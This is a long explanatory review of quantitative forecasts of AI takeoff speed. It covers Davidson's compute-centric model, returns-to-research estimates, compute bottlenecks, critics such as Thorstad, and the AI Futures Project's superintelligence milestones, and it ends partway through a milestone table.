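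The ceiling on performance may also differ between chess and other tasks. Perfect play limits how far any chess program can get ahead of a champion, however much computation it uses. Some tasks have lower ceilings, such as noughts and crosses, where nobody can be much better than a careful adult. Scientific discovery may have a much higher one, in which case gains might not fade as they do in chess. The decline in Elo gained per doubling of computation is therefore weak evidence that general intelligence has sharply diminishing returns.

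Most definitions of superintelligence also exclude systems that are strong at only one game, such as Stockfish. Chess clocks limit thinking time, but Elo ratings don't account for hardware costs, so they can't show whether a system beats people at a reasonable price. Even between chess and Go, the computing power needed to reach the champion's level differed by a factor of about 7,500, if one compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo Lee. A general system would have to surpass the best people at thousands of tasks that are less alike than these two games.

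## Tom Davidson's 2023 estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. He built the Full Takeoff Model to forecast progress from AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work to AI that can do all of it, but his estimate for superintelligence rests mostly on a separate and much shorter argument.

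### How the model works

Davidson assumes that AGI could have been trained with the algorithms of 2020, given enough computation and two to five years for experts to experiment with it. His median guess for the amount needed is 10³⁶ FLOP, about 300 billion times the largest training run known in mid-2022. He measures training runs in effective compute, with 2020 as the base year. The model repeats four steps.

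1. It calculates the effective compute in the largest training run:

   effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

   If all three factors double, effective compute rises eightfold.

2. It converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. With Davidson's preferred settings, AI can do 20% of them at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year.

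3. It calculates how much AI speeds up research and the economy. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1−x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit the benefit. Davidson's best guess is that the total speedup cannot exceed 1/(1−x)³. Automating half of the tasks therefore makes research between two and eight times as fast.

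4. It converts the extra research into better software and chips. From past data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles software efficiency 1.25 times and FLOP per dollar about five times. A larger economy also has more money to spend on chips. All three factors in the first step grow, and the cycle starts again.

With Davidson's preferred settings, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 12 years if AI does not help with the work, and about five years if it does. He also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. The median was three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

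### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

The central quantity in the model is the gap between 10³² and 10³⁶ FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks a gap of one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible. His full *Takeoff speeds report* lists the evidence and rates the weight he gives each kind from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
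|---|---|---|
| Total computation needed for AGI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| What AI could already do in 2022 | Lowers the upper limit | 3 |
| AI finds some kinds of task much harder than others | About 5 | 4 |
| Improvement with scale on one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
| Some tasks may need much longer training episodes | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability across species | About 3 | 2 |
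| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Partly automating a job is difficult | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP of training and a system trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could not do a fifth of cognitive tasks, the gap between the training compute needed for a fifth of those tasks and for AGI must be less than nine orders of magnitude.

Language models provide some of the evidence for a gap of about five orders of magnitude. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. After trying both, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Two 300-fold increases multiply compute by 90,000, or about 10^5. Extrapolations of test scores also suggested that future GPT models would need about 10,000 times as much computation to master some language benchmarks as to master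 others. Tasks in the real economy vary more than those benchmarks do, so the spread in computation should be wider.

Longer training episodes could widen the gap further. A model might learn simple tasks from ten-second episodes but need month-long episodes, about 260,000 times as long, to learn how to run a project. Davidson gives this argument little weight because he doesn't know whether AGI will need such long episodes.

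However, partial automation is difficult. Suppose AI can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Preparing that plan may take someone as long as writing the presentation. Companies might therefore get little use from AI until it can do nearly the whole job. In that case, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks would be almost as capable as AI that can do them all.

Davidson acknowledges that most of these numbers are guesses about how to interpret weak evidence. The brain comparisons also treat ability as a single scale, although a calculator that multiplies large numbers better than any person can't do tasks outside mathematics.

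This gap of four orders of magnitude ends at AGI. It is easily confused with the gap between AGI and superintelligence, partly because Davidson and Bostrom both write about "takeoff". Bostrom means the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, whereas Davidson means the period that ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks. The model's mathematical documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, likewise describes its subject as the time from partial to total automation of the economy. A blog post about the report, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gives separate figures for the two periods, with about three years for AI to go from 20% to 100% of tasks and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

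### Less than a year to superintelligence

Davidson defines AGI as AI, either one system or many working together, that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He defines superintelligence as AI that "very significantly surpasses humans" at nearly all of these tasks. He doesn't specify the margin or say whether "humans" means professionals or the best experts.

Davidson's main argument, in the summary that Open Philanthropy published, is that AGI would let developers increase their research effort on software more than tenfold, and software efficiency is already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort means ten times the pace, efficiency would double ten times in the first year, a 1,024-fold gain, or about three orders of magnitude.

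However, the Full Takeoff Model assumes a slower rate of one doubling every 2.5 years. Efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, had doubled every 16 months, but Davidson expected slower progress towards AGI because researchers get quicker feedback on an established test. If the model's rate sped up tenfold, efficiency would double four times in a year, a 16-fold gain or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The argument for a very short wait therefore relies on a rate that Davidson considered too optimistic for the model.

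With ten times the effort, progress would also fall below ten times the old pace within a year, because each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. Davidson expects cumulative research spending to be growing by about 25% a year before AI takes over. A year at ten times the effort would raise the cumulative total to 3.5 times its old level, which is 1.8 doublings. Each of those doublings would produce 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so efficiency would rise about fivefold. The table shows the same calculation for larger increases in effort, and for the returns that the ImageNet data implied before Davidson halved them.

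| Research effort compared with before AGI | Gain in a year at 1.25 software doublings per doubling of research | Gain in a year at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 23 times |
| 100 times | 59 times | 3,400 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

These figures hold effort constant during the year, although better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers. They depend heavily on the size of the AI workforce, and "more than tenfold" could be a large understatement.

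Davidson's full report estimates the size of that workforce. He supposes that about 20,000 good researchers currently double software efficiency every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, he expects a doubling to take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. If developers train AGI in four months with 10³² FLOP of effective compute, then use a tenth of that computing capacity for research, they can run about 100 million AGIs that each need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Dividing the work among them gives about two weeks for the first doubling, though Davidson more cautiously says about a month.

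This calculation treats an AGI as equal to a human researcher. Davidson guesses it might be 60 times as productive, because it could think much faster, work without sleep and stay motivated. But large teams duplicate work, and his rough guess about this effect implies that ten times as many researchers make progress only 4.6 times as fast.

He also expects computing hardware to be improving quickly by then, because earlier AI systems will have helped design chips and run factories. In the simulations, one year before AI can do all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time is already 0.2 years for software efficiency and 0.3 years for FLOP per dollar. If both rates continued for a year, effective compute would rise about 300-fold, even with no increase in spending.

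These arguments make very fast progress after AGI plausible, but Davidson never estimates how much more effective compute superintelligence needs than AGI, and his conclusion depends on the size of that gap. If effective compute doubles ten times a year, a gap of one order of magnitude takes four months to close, and a gap of four orders takes 16 months. At four doublings a year, the same gaps take ten months and a little over three years. His estimate of "less than a year" is therefore right only if the gap is below three orders of magnitude at the faster pace, or below 1.2 at the slower one.

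There might also be no gap between AGI and superintelligence. Davidson treats the ability to run 10 billion AGIs as a sign that AI's collective abilities significantly exceed humanity's. With his median training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, developers could run about 10 trillion AGIs as soon as they had trained one. Superintelligence would then arrive together with AGI, if a large enough number of AGIs counts as superintelligence. If each system must think far better than a person, the number of copies only affects how quickly they can design a better system.

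### Data, experiments and long training runs

A commenter on Davidson's post about the report argued that he had left out training data. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which can bring them to about human level and perhaps somewhat beyond. To go much further, the commenter argued, they would need an even larger body of superhuman science, engineering and art. Somebody would have to create it, partly by building instruments and running physical experiments. The same problem would return each time AI reached the limits of its data.

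Davidson acknowledges that his model leaves out data. He thinks including it could make progress slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can get more data. He suggests that a fuller model would measure the gap between AGI and superintelligence in both computation and data. He also notes that the supply of high-quality data, unlike computation, isn't already doubling every one to three years.

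The objection is weaker where AI can learn from its own practice, as it did in Go, and much stronger in fields like medicine and materials science. If each advance in such a field depends on the result of a six-month experiment, even a billion AI researchers can make only two successive advances a year. Davidson defines superintelligence as covering nearly all cognitive tasks, so many slow fields would delay it, though a few might not.

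AI research also needs experiments, which use computation. Davidson argues that if software efficiency doubles, an experiment of the same kind takes half as much computation, so developers can run twice as many on the same chips. A shortage of chips would stop progress only if each doubling of efficiency took more than twice as many experiments as the last. Researchers could also test ideas on smaller models, or stop a training run once its result was clear.

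This reply works best for research that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities. Experiments aimed at new abilities may need larger models, which would cancel some of the savings in compute. Davidson accepts this and would not be surprised if the need for experiments blocked progress after a couple of orders of magnitude. Partly for this reason, he lowered his probability that software could improve at an accelerating rate on fixed chips to about 65%, and his estimate of how far it would improve from five orders of magnitude to two or three. If superintelligence needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AGI, two or three would probably not be enough without more chips.

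Training time could also slow progress. If each new generation takes four months to train, developers can train only three in a year, however many researchers they have. They could avoid some of this delay by updating an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, but how well that would work is one of Davidson's open questions.

He mentions one more exception, for AGI that turns out to need less than 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute. Such an AGI could take longer to become superintelligent, because there might be too few copies to speed up research much. With the other assumptions from his workforce estimate, 10²⁸ FLOP would provide only about 10,000 AGIs, half the number of human researchers he started from.

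Davidson expects superintelligence within a year of AGI despite these obstacles, unless people choose to go more slowly. He writes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that they definitely should slow down.

### How the inputs have aged

Some critics thought Davidson's date for AGI was too early. With Davidson's encouragement, Trent Kannegieter posted a review giving five arguments for later dates. The discussion under *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* covers the risk to chip supplies from Taiwan and the difficulty of dividing research among many workers. With one setting for that difficulty, full automation arrived in 2027 under Davidson's aggressive assumptions and in 2040 under his preferred ones.

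Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but computation and algorithms then advanced faster than expected, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With updated inputs, the median date in Davidson's model moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A rough calculation gives similar dates. If software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, it grows only 1.3-fold a year, compared with the threefold gain that Genewein and colleagues use and the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. After six years at those higher rates, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to between 7 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 software. If hardware and spending together multiply effective compute by another 3.75 a year, it reaches 10³⁶ FLOP about four to seven years after 2026, even if AI does not accelerate progress further.

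By the same calculation, AI in 2026 is still below the 10³² FLOP at which Davidson expected it to be able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks. If it can already do a fifth, he overestimated the training requirements, and AGI may be closer than the updated model predicts.

In the simple argument about superintelligence, making software progress ten times as fast would add 4.8 orders of magnitude in a year if the starting rate were threefold a year, and 7.8 if it were sixfold, compared with 1.2 at Davidson's cautious rate. But AI assistance and rapidly growing experiment compute have already contributed to recent progress, so adding ten times as many researchers without adding chips would probably not make software improve ten times as fast.

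## How far self-improvement can go on a fixed stock of chips

Davidson's 2023 estimate relied partly on AI designing better chips and on companies buying more of them. Factories and data centres take years to build, but a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately. AI that had just automated AI research would therefore start with roughly the chips its developer already had. How much of the compute gap it could close with those chips depends on how fast it finds better software and how much software can improve.

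Companies have already automated part of this research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

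### The feedback equation

Most models of self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers its percentage growth rate by 29% when research labour stays the same.

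With a fixed human workforce, growth therefore slows down. Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows as the software improves. If C is the stock of chips, L = C × A in suitable units, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) when C is fixed. The growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for a rising growth rate as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

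Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the doubled workforce makes progress 1.52 times as fast, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 1.41. The next doubling therefore comes about 7% faster. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and growth slows by about 10% with each doubling.

Ord works with the exponent on A in the second equation, 1 + λ − β, written here as q (Ord writes r). Since q is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, the two thresholds are the same. In the two examples, q is 1.1 and 0.85.

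Progress does not necessarily accelerate when a technology helps to design its successor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier. It saved Xerox's engineers some time, which must have helped them design the next copier slightly sooner, but the effect died out almost immediately.

### How large r is

Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months.

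*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives ranges for such estimates. The central estimate is 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21), 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09), and 0.83 for computer chess. Chess software has improved enormously, but the chess estimate implies that its progress would have slowed down even if chess programs could have done all the research themselves.

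In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times to reach a median of 1.2.

| Consideration | r after including it |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
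| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger clusters, for which they could invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

These adjustments involve a lot of guesswork. Without the allowance for more capable AI, which doubles r, the final figure would be below 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so their evidence doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

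The adjustment for cluster size may be too small. Tadepalli cites experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs, such as the transformer. The remaining gain was about 2.6-fold in 11 years, or 9% a year. If only this part continued on a fixed stock of chips, r would be about 0.1. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a developer that already owns a very large cluster could still discover methods that work well at that size.

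### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company gets AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but the number of chips stays the same. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers the chips can run.

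Three parameters largely determine the results.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A fourth parameter, for how much parallel researchers get in each other's way, affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down.

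The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because researchers also need chips for experiments. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, labour and chips matter equally, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of the square root of 30, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by only 2.8, because they duplicate some work, for a total speed-up of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

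They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten years into one. They put the chance of three years of progress in four months at about 40%. They assume that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a 1,000-fold increase and ten years is a ten-billion-fold increase.

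At the median settings, feedback contributes little to this result. Software starts doubling every 11 days. According to the model's equations, the pace peaks after about eight doublings at only about 16% above its initial level, because r has by then fallen below 1. After a year software has doubled about 26 times, which is a little over three years of overall progress. If the initial speed had stayed constant, the year would have brought four years of progress. The median forecast thus depends mostly on how much faster research becomes on the first day. Compressing ten years of progress into one would probably take both a high r and distant limits.

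Some researchers expect much less. According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

### The limits of software efficiency

Software cannot improve forever, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. To estimate how much further it can improve, both pairs of researchers compare AI training with human learning. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train if training compute kept growing at its historical rate. If GPT-6 were as capable as a person, it would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn, so better software might eventually reduce training compute by that factor.

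Reaching human efficiency would take about 17 doublings, but progress might stop sooner. If it is equally likely to stop after any number of doublings up to 17, the median gain is only about 300-fold.

The 100,000-fold figure also depends on how much compute it takes to train the first human-level AI. Davidson and Houlden assume 10²⁸ FLOP, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the first human-level AI could take even less than Davidson and Houlden assume. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be only 100 times less efficient than a person, the bottom of their range of two to six orders of magnitude.

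AI can probably surpass human learning, and Davidson and Houlden think it could eventually do so by another four to ten orders of magnitude. The biggest possible gain comes from more experience. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of information in 30 years, assuming one per second. Language models usually train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If the same proportion suited brains, a model could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less training compute. Nobody knows whether that proportion suits brains, so they put this gain at 10-fold to 100,000-fold.

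They add smaller gains from other sources. Better teaching material might help by a factor of 3 to 300, and escaping the physical constraints on brains, such as slow signals between distant regions, by 3 to 100. Their high estimates for all the sources multiply to 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. The total distance from AI that automates research to the limits of software is then 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

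The range measures how much more capable AI could become with a fixed amount of training compute. Davidson and Houlden think there could be much less room to reduce the compute needed to train the same AI. They acknowledge that the gains they describe are far larger than any in the historical record. The largest documented gain they found was a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model equivalent to GPT-2.

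### Experiments still need chips

Software efficiency cannot improve quickly if every new idea needs a large experiment and the number of chips is fixed. The severity of this problem depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace experiment compute with labour, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

The table shows how much a company's effective research effort grows when it multiplies its AI labour without adding chips, assuming labour and experiment compute are equally important at first.

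| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers are added. In this example, the ceiling is twice the original level.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress accelerates for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's importance in research. Davidson and Houlden assume this case and give labour a weight of one half, which their r of 1.2 already includes. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed human workforce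 could then produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies increase their compute per employee by σ percent. To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected a total of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental prices.

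Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers during this period, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58. If σ is that high, labour can easily replace compute, and a software intelligence explosion is plausible.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, making research depend on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. As models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, but companies still paid for these experiments instead of hiring more people. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

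The data are too weak to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices in another way.

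Davidson argued in 2023 that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Much of this benefit disappears in Whitfill and Wu's second version. If software becomes twice as efficient, the effective compute available for experiments doubles, but so does the effective compute used by the largest model, so a company can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments.

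Companies might get around this constraint by learning more from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicted the result at full size, the compute for one large experiment could run a thousand tests. Being able to make such predictions would not change the condition for an explosion if that ability stayed fixed, but it might if the ability kept improving. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases. They consider the evidence on experiment compute mixed, and want companies to report how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

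The AI Futures Project interviewed AI researchers, who thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute for experiments. This suggests that labour can replace some compute, but a guess about a tenfold change doesn't show what would happen after a thousandfold one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of compute for training models and for running AI researchers as possible bottlenecks, in addition to a shortage for experiments.

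### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doubts that growth could stay fast enough for long enough, and argues that defenders of such an extraordinary claim need extraordinary evidence.

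He compares it with forecasts of world population. In 1960 a model projected that accelerating growth would make the population infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can reply that they don't expect infinite growth either. Davidson and Houlden, for example, let r fall to zero as software reaches its limits. Acceleration only has to last long enough to cross the compute gap, though that is much easier if the gap is three orders of magnitude than if it is ten.

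Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving only because spending on research rose enormously. But β already accounts for this effect. By Davidson's 2023 estimate, each doubling of cumulative research spending on chips still doubled FLOP per dollar about five times, so research productivity can fall steeply while r remains well above 1. Human workforces usually can't grow fast enough to compensate for the fall, but an AI workforce that doubles each time software efficiency doubles might.

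This reply doesn't fully meet Thorstad's demand for evidence, because r might fall. He makes a similar point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested that a 10% increase in intelligence would lead to at least a 10% increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers cited Alan Turing, whose design ability let him help invent the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is weak evidence about later stages. Estimates of r have the same weakness, since they come from a period when both chips and research staff grew quickly.

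Thorstad also objects that any step AI cannot speed up will limit the whole process. Full automation removes the human part of AI research, but experiments and training runs still take time. His worries about the cost and physical limits of new chips matter less here, because a software intelligence explosion doesn't need new chips.

His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only steady gains in chess and Go ratings. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

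Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. But Thorstad could reasonably reply that "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scale.

### The time each cycle takes

The equation for dA/dt treats feedback as continuous, but an AI system can't benefit from a better successor until that successor has been designed, trained and tested. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that including it changes the predictions.

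In the continuous equation, if q is above 1, efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. If each cycle instead takes a fixed three months, efficiency is finite on every date, because only a finite number of cycles have taken place. Growth can still be much faster than exponential. If the gain doubles each cycle, from twofold to fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, efficiency rises 1,024-fold in the first year and about 67 million-fold in the second.

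Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many cycles finish before then, so the generation time must approach zero fast enough for the cycles' total length to be finite. If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. Generation times of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also approach zero, but too slowly for the cycles to fit into any finite time.

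Ord doubts that developers could shorten the cycle without limit. An AI system might take only seconds to rewrite the tools and instructions around a fixed model, but those gains would soon run out unless the model improved too, and training a new model takes months. He therefore expects the growth rate to climb while machines take over from people, then level off at a fast exponential pace, and finally fall as software approaches its limits.

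Training time matters less when the gap to close is finite. Four three-month training cycles would close a 1,000-fold gap in a year if each raised effective compute just 5.6-fold. Developers could also use some of their software gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and each halving uses up one doubling of software. This changed their probabilities by at most two percentage points.

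Ord adds that nobody can confirm from a limited period of growth that efficiency is heading for infinity, because the outcome also depends on all the later cycles. He also warns that progress need not keep accelerating to be dangerous. AI that made research ten times as fast, and no faster, would still bring a decade of progress every year.

### Better AI researchers or just more of them

In the feedback equation, enough weak researchers are equivalent to one excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

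Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks, whose share shrinks but never reaches zero.

An intelligence explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast people do theirs. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. In that case, a company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 10,000 can never have more than 11,000 researchers' worth of labour, however many tasks its AI learns to do.

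Tadepalli estimates a version of r for each. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to software. He estimates from the range of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. This gives returns of 3.45, well above 1.

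Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1 and an explosion occurred. In 37%, only capability improved fast enough. In 7%, only efficiency did, and in the last 7%, neither did. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges for the inputs come from scattered and noisy historical data.

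The most important unknown is how fast AI is getting more efficient. When the simulations are ranked by efficiency growth, none in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% in the fastest fifth did. At Tadepalli's central estimates, lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute entirely, so his model does not address the objection that Whitfill and Wu examine. If their second estimate is right, many of the simulated explosions would probably not happen. On the other hand, when AI becomes better than the best people at a task, the model counts this only as a gain in efficiency, so it leaves out explosions that might come from superhuman research taste (the judgement of which ideas to pursue).

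### From effective compute to superintelligence

None of these models includes an estimate of how much effective compute superintelligence needs, and their equations have no point at which AI becomes superintelligent. Whitfill, Wu and Tadepalli ask whether progress would accelerate, and Ord asks what form the acceleration would take. Ord's "labour explosion" is closer to a collective superintelligence than to a quality superintelligence.

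Davidson and Houlden go furthest, but they borrow the crucial step from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt guessed that a million times more effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. By that guess, a company that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, would then have 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking at 120 times human speed.

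Greenblatt used rankings within a profession to describe how much more capable the superintelligent researchers would be. Moving from 1,000th best to best improves a person's rank by three orders of magnitude, and he guessed that a millionfold increase in effective compute would bring an improvement of eight orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world. The superintelligent researchers would then be ahead of the best human by nearly three times as much as the best human is ahead of that employee.

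This puts the gap between top experts and superintelligence in AI research at six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold. That figure is a guess that the simulations do not test, since they only convert a given gap into a forecast. A 1,000-fold gap has about a 60% chance of closing within a year on fixed chips, and a ten-billion-fold gap about a 20% chance, so the chance for a millionfold gap lies somewhere between. By the same estimates, software alone could never close a gap of more than 16 orders of magnitude.

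These figures also count software improvement from when AI automates AI research, which may happen before AI can do nearly all other cognitive tasks. Some of the possible improvement would then happen before AGI arrived, leaving less for the step to superintelligence.

For some tasks, no amount of effective compute may be enough. Ord points out that even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce AI that excels at tasks whose results nobody can score reliably. If superintelligence is defined to include such tasks, reaching it may require data that better software and more computation cannot supply.

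## The AI Futures Project: superintelligence measured by gaps between people

Forecasting when self-improving AI will become superintelligent requires a threshold, and the AI Futures Project proposed one in December 2025. To count as superintelligent, an AI must, at virtually all cognitive tasks, have a lead over the best humans that is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

Suppose a typical translator scores 100 points on some test and the best translator in the world scores 140. A superintelligence would have to beat the best translator by twice that 40-point gap, for a score of 220. It would need a similar lead in nearly every other kind of mental work.

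### The milestones

The project defines four milestones that come before superintelligence.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Resources allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the human coders at an AI company | 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's best researcher | A further 1% of the company's compute |
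| Superintelligent AI researcher | Lead the best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher | The same |
| TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI) | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Half of US AI compute must be enough to do any tenth of remote jobs |
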